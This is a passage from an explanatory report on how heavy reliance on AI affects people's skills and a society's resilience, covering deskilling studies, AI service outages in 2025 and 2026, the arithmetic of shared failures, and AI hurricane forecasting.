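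Both studies probably understate what a real outage would do. Searches for virtual private networks jumped in Italy after the ban. These let users appear to be in another country, but they wouldn't help if the service itself were down. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time. Hardly anyone could have forgotten how to program that quickly, so the ban mostly shows that people worked more slowly without ChatGPT and that beginners had been attempting work they couldn't yet do alone.

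AI may also have helped some developers learn. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers in Italy took up new programming languages 8.4% less often during the country's ChatGPT ban, although this result is only weakly statistically significant.

### What happened when AI crashed

Small investors seem to trade less when they can't consult ChatGPT. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock market hours, comparing trading in five-minute intervals with the same minutes on the previous five trading days. During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The study had no data on which investors used ChatGPT, but if 40% did and they traded as much as everyone else, their trading volume would have fallen by about 14%.

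Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao also found that trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT*). They conclude that the market lost some well-informed trades. The other outage study interprets the loss as mainly herd behaviour, because prices became less volatile and investors seemed to disagree with each other more, which would mean the outages did the market some good. In both studies, some people stopped doing a task when the tool stopped. This did little harm because most trades can wait an hour, whereas a missed insulin injection can be dangerous.

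The best evidence that people can keep what they learn from AI comes from a company that sells business software. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 of its customer-support workers, who answered customers by text chat. The firm gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. With it they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and new or less skilled workers resolved about 30% more.

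The AI assistant sometimes crashed, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. One morning in September 2020, for example, a software engineer brought it down while testing how much traffic it could take. During these outages, workers' chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before the firm introduced AI, compared with about 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. If the workers had merely been relying on it, they should have slowed down when it crashed, perhaps to below their earlier speed. But outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, and customers may have had different problems on those days.

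During outages, workers who had used the assistant for one month were little faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Only workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these workers learned by trying phrases they would not have chosen themselves and seeing how customers responded.

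Shorter chats during an outage were not necessarily better, because workers without help might have ended conversations early, and the researchers couldn't tell whether customers' problems were solved. When the assistant was working, it slightly lowered the quality of the most skilled workers' chats, yet they followed its suggestions more and more.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Some doctors seem to have become worse at finding early signs of bowel cancer after working with AI for three months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look through the large bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them.

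*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics used the software on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years' experience.

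In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, the doctors missed growths in about six patients in every hundred that they would have found before. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous ones, didn't change, but there were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

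The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the figure, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The link with AI remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, notes that the season, changes in the mix of patients or a trend already under way could still explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against blaming AI alone. If AI did cause the fall, three months seems very quick for doctors to forget what they learned over decades. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. That would be a lapse of attention, and attention might come back faster than knowledge.

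A trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least five millimetres across in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

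The detection rate of the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The remaining gain may not reflect learning, because it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. Three of the seven, who had found fewer polyps than the group's average from the start, did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, which raised the group's rate. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's result as reassuring too.

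The Norwegian figures are precise enough to make a fall in detection as large as the Polish one unlikely. But the Norwegian study, unlike the Polish one, did not count growths under five millimetres, which are probably the first that an inattentive doctor would miss. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. It is still unclear whether AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy, and the Polish result is a good reason to keep checking.

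### Practice and giving up

People who use AI for only 15 minutes can then do worse without it than people who never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, volunteers worked on 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

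That experiment had a flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They left out anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check by asking it, so the AI group kept more weak solvers. They repeated the experiment with a screening test that everyone took unaided beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. That gap was still larger than chance would easily explain, but the difference in how often people skipped problems was not.

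People's results depended more on how they had used the chatbot than on whether they had one. Most said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI, and the few who had ignored the chatbot solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so their attitude to the task may explain part of the difference.

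People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Those who worked alone had just done 11 practice problems with corrections, while those who asked for answers had skipped that practice. Liu and colleagues add that quick answers may make people less willing to struggle. If so, this could matter a great deal in an outage, when somebody has to keep trying. But the volunteers received a fixed fee and knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, so they had much less reason to persist than a carer with a patient waiting.

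*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants were tested without AI, could request its help during a middle phase, and were then tested again without it. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final test, and people asked more often when help was cheaper.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) analyses the practice records of 10,419 people on the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had been on teams for the leading international contests. For newer members of this elite group, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results in contests that banned AI. This may be because the contests selected people who used AI to practise more and left out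 people who used it to practise less, though both kinds of user can submit identical work.

Going without AI can also show people what they never learned. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students in their twenties, to avoid chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. They worked more slowly than they had expected. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and others put tasks off until the study was over. A junior developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug". One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted she could.

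The four days had benefits too. Several participants understood their work better or felt that it was more their own, and some who reluctantly asked other people for help found that help better than the chatbot's. A study of ten people can't show how common any of this is. The participants also knew when they would get their chatbots back, so they could easily postpone tasks. Oh and colleagues argue that the gaps show only that people had organised their work around a tool they expected to have, not that they had lost skills. That explanation fits the slow web searches better than the case of the student who couldn't code.

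### Why some people learn and others decline

The table shows how long people had used AI before they lost it.

| Study | Who lost AI | Earlier use | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Online volunteers | Under 15 minutes | Solved fewer problems |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Software developers | Up to four months | Output fell, mainly among novices |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Software developers | Up to four months | No overall change, brief gain for beginners |
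| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors | About three months | Found fewer growths |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Doctors of mixed experience | 69 to 312 colonoscopies | No significant change |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support workers | Several months | Stayed faster than before AI |

Neither length of use nor experience explains the pattern. Fifteen minutes of use was harmful in one study, while three months was harmful in another and beneficial in a third. Novices suffered most from the Italian ban, but the doctors whose performance seems to have declined in Poland were veterans. Bainbridge's argument suggests that both groups can be at risk because experienced people can lose their skills and novices may never acquire them.

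Whether people keep doing the skilled part of the work seems to matter more. The support workers still ran each conversation themselves, followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, and saw how customers reacted to each reply. The volunteers who asked for hints kept working on the problems, while those who asked for answers did not. The colonoscopy software, by contrast, takes over some of the looking, which is the skilled part. This explanation comes from comparing a few very different studies, and it doesn't account for the Norwegian doctors, who used the same type of tool as the Polish doctors and were no worse afterwards.

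AI agents would be a harder test than any of these. When an agent plans the whole care round and reports only the result, the worker gets no hints and no practice. Nobody has yet measured what workers who rely on an agent this way can do without it after several years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why finding out may take a long time. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while companies that run AI services can see how millions of people use them but not what those people could do alone.

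### When the staff have gone too

In almost all these studies, a person lost AI while their job, employer and colleagues stayed the same. An organisation that has relied on AI for years may also have cut staff, which could matter more than any loss of skill.

Suppose the care company in the imaginary town once had five coordinators, who each arranged 40 visits a day. It now has one, who oversees an agent that arranges all 200. When the agent fails, she arranges visits by hand. If she is as good as she ever was, she can arrange 40. If she is out of practice and 15% slower, about the size of the drop among Italy's novice programmers, she can arrange 34. In that case, 166 visits a day are not arranged, 160 because the other four coordinators are gone and six because she is out of practice.

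She may also get quicker by Wednesday, but the company can't hire and train four people by then. It could ring its former coordinators if it still has their numbers and they haven't moved away. If she knows which patients are most urgent, she could put them first, which would prevent much of the harm. A coordinator who used to look after 40 people probably knew that, but one who supervises an agent handling 200 may not.

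No study here shows how often companies make such cuts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on the mix of staff the firm hired. They say firms might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by developing AI that replaces workers altogether. In their study, newer workers with the assistant were less likely to leave. But a manager might be tempted to cut staff by results like those of the Procter & Gamble experiment, in which one person with AI did about as well as two without.

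If cutting staff means the company no longer hires junior coordinators, nobody will learn the work from the one who remains. She learned to plan a round by hand, as Bainbridge's operators had learned to run their plants, but when she retires her successor will have worked only with the agent.

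## How AI services fail and how far a failure can spread

When the agent in the imaginary town stops on Tuesday morning, the one coordinator left at the care company needs to know why, because the cause affects how long she will have to manage alone and whether another supplier's agent could do the job in the meantime.

### Four kinds of failure

On 14 July 2026, some people couldn't load ChatGPT's website or sign in for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) explains that a change to how it routed web traffic had sent too many requests to a small part of its capacity. The service recovered after its engineers reversed the change. Outages that begin like this are often short, because engineers can undo the change once they find it.

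A silent failure can go on for much longer. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept running. One of them could insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English reply. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic traced the bugs, which its own tests had missed. This kind of fault may not count as downtime, because companies calculate downtime mostly from errors, and a wrong answer that arrives promptly may not be recorded as an error.

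If the care company's agent dropped a patient from its visit list, even a careful coordinator might not notice. She might check ten visits on the list every morning for years and find them all correct, because the missing patient isn't on it. She would find him only by comparing the agent's list with one it didn't make, such as a printed schedule kept in a drawer, but people are unlikely to check that while everything seems to be working.

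If an AI agent drops a patient from a company's round of visits without anyone noticing, the first person to spot it would probably be someone outside the company. A patient whose daughter rings every evening might be back on the round within a day, but one whom nobody rings could wait for weeks. Social ties may therefore matter more in a silent failure than in an outage, when the company knows it has to look for people. If the same agent plans the rounds of 500 companies and drops one patient from each, 500 people miss their visits, and each company sees what looks like an isolated mistake.

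An AI service also stops when it loses something it depends on, such as electricity, a data centre or a network. In November 2026 Microsoft's email service, Outlook, failed in many countries, and its AI assistant, Copilot, had problems at the same time. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade and a later network change. That explanation does not suggest a fault in the AI model.

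Finally, a company or a government may withdraw a service on purpose, as Italy's data protection authority did when it banned ChatGPT in 2023. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many had complained. Engineers can't repair a deliberate withdrawal, since nothing is broken, and it lasts until somebody reverses the decision. A withdrawal may also follow another kind of failure. For example, a company that discovers its agent has been losing patients might switch it off while it looks for the fault.

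### Shared weaknesses and spreading faults

Suppose the care company pays a second supplier in case the first one fails. Both suppliers' agents could still stop at the same time if they ran in the same data centre and it lost power. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a weakness.

The second agent could also fail because the first one did. If thousands of customers switched to it within an hour, it might not have the capacity to serve them. This is a cascading failure, in which a fault at one service causes a fault at the next, and it can happen even if the two agents have nothing in common except their customers.

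In a common-cause failure, the second agent would have stopped even if the first had kept working, so the remedy is a second supplier that doesn't use the same data centre. In a cascade, the second agent stops because the first did, and the remedy is spare capacity or a rule about whom to turn away when there isn't enough. Careful customers can make a cascade worse, because if every care company in the country has sensibly chosen the same backup, they will all switch to it at once.

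When one AI supplier fails, the others may not have enough spare capacity to serve its customers. Suppose three suppliers can each serve 100 units of demand and are running at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other two can serve only 200 of the 240 units, leaving about a sixth of customers without service. If the remaining suppliers don't turn anyone away, the overload may slow the service for everybody.

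People switching from one failed AI service may have overloaded another on 4 June 2024. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were all down that morning. ChatGPT's home page showed a message that it was at capacity, Perplexity had received a surge of requests, and Claude's site showed a different sort of error. The surge could have come from people looking for a substitute or from an ordinary busy morning.

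### The morning of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT and Claude failed together again on 3 September 2026, this time with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Walker (2026) wrote that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages were common, but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once.

The companies' status pages give the best record of what happened. The monitoring service Pulsetic keeps timestamped copies in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) for Claude and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) for OpenAI. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of the Grok outage from SpaceXAI's record. The table uses Universal Time, which was seven hours ahead of California.

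| Service | Company reported problems from | Problems ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | Infrastructure issues |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | Outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 | 16:55 | A routing error |

These entries do not mean that every user lost access. Anthropic listed seven affected models, and all but two had recovered by 15:25. OpenAI said its routing error made ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, unavailable for some users. The error began at about 14:43, so people probably had the fewest alternatives in the 40 minutes or so before most of Claude's models recovered. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but according to eWeek, Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

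The Claude and Grok outages may have had a shared cause, because they began within minutes of each other and Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that in May Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, though it also uses other firms' computers. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers, but did not name them or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis. The link is still an inference, because Anthropic had not said whether its problem came from Memphis when Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) appeared.

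ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later, which is evidence against a shared cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention a surge in users. Some users on X suggested that people shut out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The timing fits that explanation, and the July outage showed that bad routing can overload part of ChatGPT's capacity. The cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were operating normally.

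Little is known about what users did that morning, though many complained or joked about the outage on social media. The University of Iowa, which had seen no direct effects on campus, told its staff and students to try again in a few moments and to use other tools for critical tasks. That was good advice for an outage of two or three hours, but it assumed that the other tools would work, and three of the best-known ones didn't. OpenAI also warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to reconnect the device after the outage.

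Customers need to know what caused an outage so they can plan for the next one. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause they can't judge how likely a repeat is or how concentrated their dependence has become. For example, a care company that pays for both Claude and Grok would want to know whether both depend on the same data center in Memphis.

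### What a second supplier is worth

A second supplier protects a customer best if the two services fail independently, meaning that a failure at one doesn't make a failure at the other more likely. In early September 2026, Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* page, which tracks complaints from users, listed 22 ChatGPT incidents over 12 months, with total downtime of 22 hours and 29 minutes. By this rough measure, ChatGPT was down for 0.257% of the year and available for about 99.74% of it.

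If two services with that record failed independently, each would be down for 0.257% of the year, including 0.257% of the time the other was down. Both would therefore be down at once for about 3.5 minutes a year.

Now assume that 10% of each service's downtime has a cause they share, such as a common data centre. (Nobody has measured the real share, so the 10% is only an illustration.) If *D* is each service's downtime, *T* the length of the year and *s* the shared fraction, the time when both are down is:

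*sD* + ((1 − *s*)*D*)² / *T*

The shared part, *sD*, is 2.25 hours, and the remaining downtime overlaps by chance for less than three minutes. The total overlap is about 2.3 hours, roughly 40 times longer than for independent services. A customer choosing a backup therefore gains more from one that shares little with its main supplier than from one with a slightly better record.

Outage.Report's total is probably too high for a single year. It seems to include an outage of 10 hours and 47 minutes in June 2025, and the 13 finished incidents that the site dates to the 12 months before 3 September 2026 add up to only ten hours. Ten hours of downtime a year means 99.89% availability. Two independent services with that availability would be down at the same time for about 40 seconds a year, but if a tenth of their downtime had a shared cause, they would be down together for about an hour. The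 assumption about shared causes therefore affects the result much more than the choice of total.

In early September 2026, OpenAI reported uptime of 99.95% for ChatGPT conversations and 99.55% for its agent feature, without stating the period the figures cover. Over a year, those rates would mean about four hours without conversations and about 39 hours without the agent. An agent may well fail more often than a chatbot because it needs more things to work at once, such as the model, the login, a browser and the customer's calendar. If a task needs ten independent components and each is available 99.95% of the time, all ten are available at once only 99.5% of the time. This matters for the imaginary town because it runs on agents.

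Unrelated services may also fail together because they are busy at the same times. Eleven of the latest 14 incidents on Outage.Report began between 14:00 and midnight Universal Time, which is daytime in most of the United States. This partly reflects when people are awake to complain. But if two independent services had all their downtime within the 2,080 hours of a normal working year, they would be down at the same time for about 15 minutes a year, compared with 3.5 minutes if their downtime were spread over the whole year.

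ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once for about an hour and a half on 3 September, and the same arithmetic suggests this was not pure chance. Three independent services with ChatGPT's record would all be down together for about half a second a year. Even if Claude and Grok each had ten times as much downtime, the total would be under a minute.

That makes a link between at least two of them very likely, but it doesn't prove that all three were linked. Suppose a problem in Memphis took down both Claude and Grok for about three and a half hours. ChatGPT has about 22 incidents a year, so the chance of one starting independently in that time is roughly 1% if incidents are spread evenly over the year, and 4% if they all fall in working hours. ChatGPT's incident could therefore have been a coincidence, though an unlikely one.

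### The failures of November 2026

Ten weeks later, a cluster of failures showed how hard it is to tell a shared cause from bad luck. On Thursday 12 November, Outlook and Microsoft's meeting software, Teams, stopped working for people in more than 70 countries, for almost 24 hours and in some cases longer. The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped all takeoffs nationwide. Workday, whose software handles payroll and staff records, also failed that Friday. The bank Chase had problems on Monday, and Apple did on Tuesday.

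Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the week to that Tuesday, four times the usual number (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). People looked for a single explanation.

The flight stoppage has the most detailed official account. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page, a technical problem arose at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and the agency stopped flights as a precaution. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports that network instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for controlling aircraft between airports, and that traffic did not resume until 8:15 pm. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The stop was the first nationwide one since January 2023 and the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according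 to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

Officials and the FAA's contractor all attribute the stoppage to routers, the devices that direct messages around a network, and none blames AI, but they emphasise different problems. L3Harris, the company that runs the network, found that two types of router were incompatible. It said that switching a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse, and that the system then received more messages than it could handle. Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress on 1 December that the trouble came from installing a new router on a flawed fibre line. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, also cited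 inadequate monitoring of the network. L3Harris has an interest in blaming the routers, and has asked their manufacturer for a software change.

A local fault spread because the equipment flooded the network with messages. The FAA then stopped flights nationwide, although five centres were not affected.

Microsoft blamed the capacity upgrade and the network change, Chase a software bug, and Apple a faulty internal update. Workday said a problem in its disaster-recovery system had affected its main databases. Frank reports that officials found no evidence that the Microsoft and FAA failures were connected or that a cyberattack caused either.

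Speculation centred on security patches, which companies install to close holes in their software. AI tools now find such holes faster than companies can fix them. Mark Warner, a US senator, blamed the outages on the rush to install the patches. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, likewise describes patches arriving fast and "messy", along with AI-driven cyberattacks and exhausted technical staff. It quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, who treated the FAA's ancient systems as a separate problem from the new pressures of AI.

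Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, the company that runs Downdetector, thinks the timing of these four outages was mostly coincidence. In his data, large outages, meaning more than 50,000 US reports for one company in a day, happen slightly more than once a week on average. Only two weeks in the past year had more than four. Leaving out the pandemic years, outages have become less common since about 2022. But Downdetector records complaints rather than causes, so its data can't rule out a patch as the trigger for any particular outage.

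The journalist Zack Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames outages on decades of underinvestment and postponed repairs to old software. His explanation fits the FAA, which was in the middle of replacing copper wire, better than it fits Apple. He adds that when people ask him whether a big outage is a cyberattack, the answer is almost always no.

No official finding so far supports the claim about patches. The FAA and Microsoft explanations make it unlikely, since both concern work on networks. Chase's "software bug" and Apple's "faulty internal update" could mean a hurried patch, but neither company has said so.

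Still, the general worry behind the claim is sound. Several of these failures, like ChatGPT's in July, began when somebody changed a working system. If each change carries a small risk, a company that makes twice as many changes can expect about twice as many failures, or more if it tests each change less. The alternative is to leave known security holes open to attackers. AI could therefore make ordinary services less reliable for a while, including ones whose customers never use AI.

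### What could turn hours into weeks

No long, society-wide AI outage had occurred by 5 December 2026. The latest problem was small. Some programming tasks wouldn't start, and OpenAI was investigating why on 4 December (*Intermittent errors starting and resuming Codex Cloud tasks*, 2026). The longest ChatGPT outage in Outage.Report's list, which goes back to early 2024, lasted nearly 11 hours in June 2025.

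Some of the longer reported durations are misleading. IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI Codex problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) gives a duration of 25 hours and 54 minutes, but this combines two problems. Errors in ChatGPT conversations lasted about four hours. Soon after they cleared, a fault appeared in Codex's code reviews, and the site didn't mark the incident as over until the next afternoon. At the worst point, the site judged that some users were having problems.

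An outage lasts for hours when the equipment is intact and engineers can reverse the cause. It would last for weeks only if they couldn't reverse it. For example, fire or sabotage could destroy a large data centre. After arson destroyed the cables in Berlin, repairs took more than four days, and replacing thousands of specialised chips would presumably take much longer. Attackers could also erase both the main system and its backups, a supplier could go bankrupt, or a court could order it to stop operating.

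Doubts about a model could also keep a service off after its equipment was working again. If someone had tampered with the model, or if it had been giving wrong answers for months, its owner would have to find out what was wrong before turning it back on. Restarting the server would show only that it responds, which it also does during a silent failure.

One supplier's long outage becomes a society-wide failure only if its rivals lack the capacity to serve its customers. An AI company has little reason to leave expensive computers idle in case a competitor fails. Repairs could also be slower if the engineers rely on the tools that have failed. Anthropic's engineers, for example, now take many of their questions to Claude and would have to ask each other during an outage. The September outages disrupted Codex and Claude at the same time, and programmers use both to find faults in software.

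Dependence also makes it more harmful to turn AI off on purpose, even for a good reason. In the town, the one remaining coordinator can arrange only about 34 of the agent's 200 daily visits by hand. If the agent starts missing two patients a day, switching it off to find the fault would leave about 166 visits unarranged to prevent two missed ones. She would be right to leave it running and phone around to find the missed patients. If the company still had its five coordinators, it could switch the agent off at once and nobody would miss a visit.

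A government would face the same trade-off on a larger scale if it learned that criminals had gained control of a widely used model, or that the model was behaving dangerously. Italy could ban ChatGPT with little disruption partly because the service was so new. Blocking a service that arranged home care, prescriptions and deliveries would do immediate and visible harm, while the danger it prevented might be uncertain, so officials would be tempted to wait. The supplier would also gain bargaining power, since even a hint that it might withdraw the service would worry everyone who depended on it.

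The FAA could stop flights within minutes because it has a procedure for doing so and because a plane that hasn't taken off is safe where it is. The passengers lost an evening, but a patient who needs insulin can't wait that long. A town that wants to be able to switch off its AI agents therefore needs another way to send nurses to patients' homes.

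## How AI can help societies withstand shocks

The best argument against the claim that heavy reliance on AI makes societies less able to cope with failures is that people have depended on other technologies without becoming less safe. Rich countries rely far more than poor ones on electricity, telephones and weather forecasts, yet fewer of their people die in disasters. A system that sometimes fails can still prevent much more harm than its failures cause.

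### Dependence and safety can rise together

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had no fewer natural disasters than poor ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, notes that researchers had also linked lower inequality and corruption to fewer casualties, so money is only part of the explanation.

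Kahn's comparison is about income, and rich countries have more of almost everything that protects people, including solid buildings and hospitals. It therefore can't show that dependence makes anyone safer, but it does suggest that any harm dependence did in those disasters was smaller than the advantages of being rich.

Floods and earthquakes also differ from an AI outage, in which the system people depend on fails. Blackouts are a closer comparison. The death rate was low in Spain's blackout and high in Puerto Rico's, which suggests that depending on a system is much safer if someone can restore it quickly.

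People also had decades to learn how power grids fail and to equip hospitals with generators. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from more than 100 experts, says that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. A town could come to depend on AI agents before anyone has worked out what backup it needs if they fail.

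### What AI has added to hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting provides some of the clearest evidence that AI can help in a disaster, because forecasts can be checked against the storm's actual path. Hurricanes and other tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The company's model learned from global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That improvement would have taken about ten years at the previous rate of progress.

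The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in its daily work in 2025. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared that season's forecasts with the paths the storms took. The table gives the average error in the predicted position of Atlantic storms. GFS is the US government's main global model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics.

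| Hours ahead | DeepMind model | NHC's official forecast | GFS | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 49 km | 58 km | 85 km | 170 |
| 72 | 123 km | 151 km | 238 km | 103 |
| 120 | 321 km | 312 km | 671 km | 59 |

Three days ahead, the DeepMind model's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of GFS. Five days ahead, the human forecasters were slightly better in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific the model's error was 22% smaller than theirs. The model and the forecasters predicted wind strength about equally well.

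The forecasters could see the model's predictions, so the official forecast doesn't show how well people do without AI. For the public, the important measure is how much the official warnings improved. In the Atlantic, their position errors were 5% below the average of the previous five years at three days ahead and 14% below it at four. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, since forecasts have been improving for decades.

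Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, shows how forecasters and Google DeepMind's model can work together. The official forecast four days before landfall was only about 20 kilometres out. NOAA, which runs the National Hurricane Center (NHC), ranked DeepMind's model as the best at predicting the storm's path, equal to or slightly better than the official forecast. Google DeepMind says its model also helped forecasters predict that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. But the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said the centre's own forecasts of strength beat every model at nearly every lead time, according to Ocean News' *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025). These claims can both be true if the forecasters used the model and then improved on it.

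The DeepMind model's lead in forecasting storm paths grew in 2026. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September, the model's five-day position errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models had at first pointed to south-eastern Louisiana, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that three days ahead, the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics-based systems predicted it at least a day too late.

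Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026 (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so that year's Atlantic results depend heavily on one storm. Several of the people who supplied these evaluations, including two writers of the NHC's report, also co-wrote Google DeepMind's scientific paper. This overlap matters less than it would in most fields, since anyone can check a forecast against the storm's path.

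Human forecasters still do some things better than the models. The DeepMind model's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, were more accurate than the official ones, but at first they changed much more from one run to the next. Forecasters give up a little accuracy to avoid these changes, because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours. In 2025, a European AI model predicted storms' paths well but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. Its developers found the fault and released a correction in August 2026. A weather model's mistakes at least become apparent within days, unlike many silent failures.

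None of these figures measures lives saved. An extra day's warning helps only people who hear it, believe it and have somewhere to go. Neighbours passed on the most effective warnings in Salgar and Mocoa, so better forecasts probably make ties between neighbours more useful. They also don't weaken those ties, because few people ever relied on neighbours to predict hurricanes.

The best-measured benefit comes from a specialised tool that a small number of forecasters use, while the feared loss comes from agents that take over everyday arrangements. A country can have AI hurricane forecasts and still let its volunteers organise their own rotas. In this respect, the benefit is weaker evidence against the claim that heavy reliance on AI leaves a society less able to cope when systems fail.

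### Other ways AI could help

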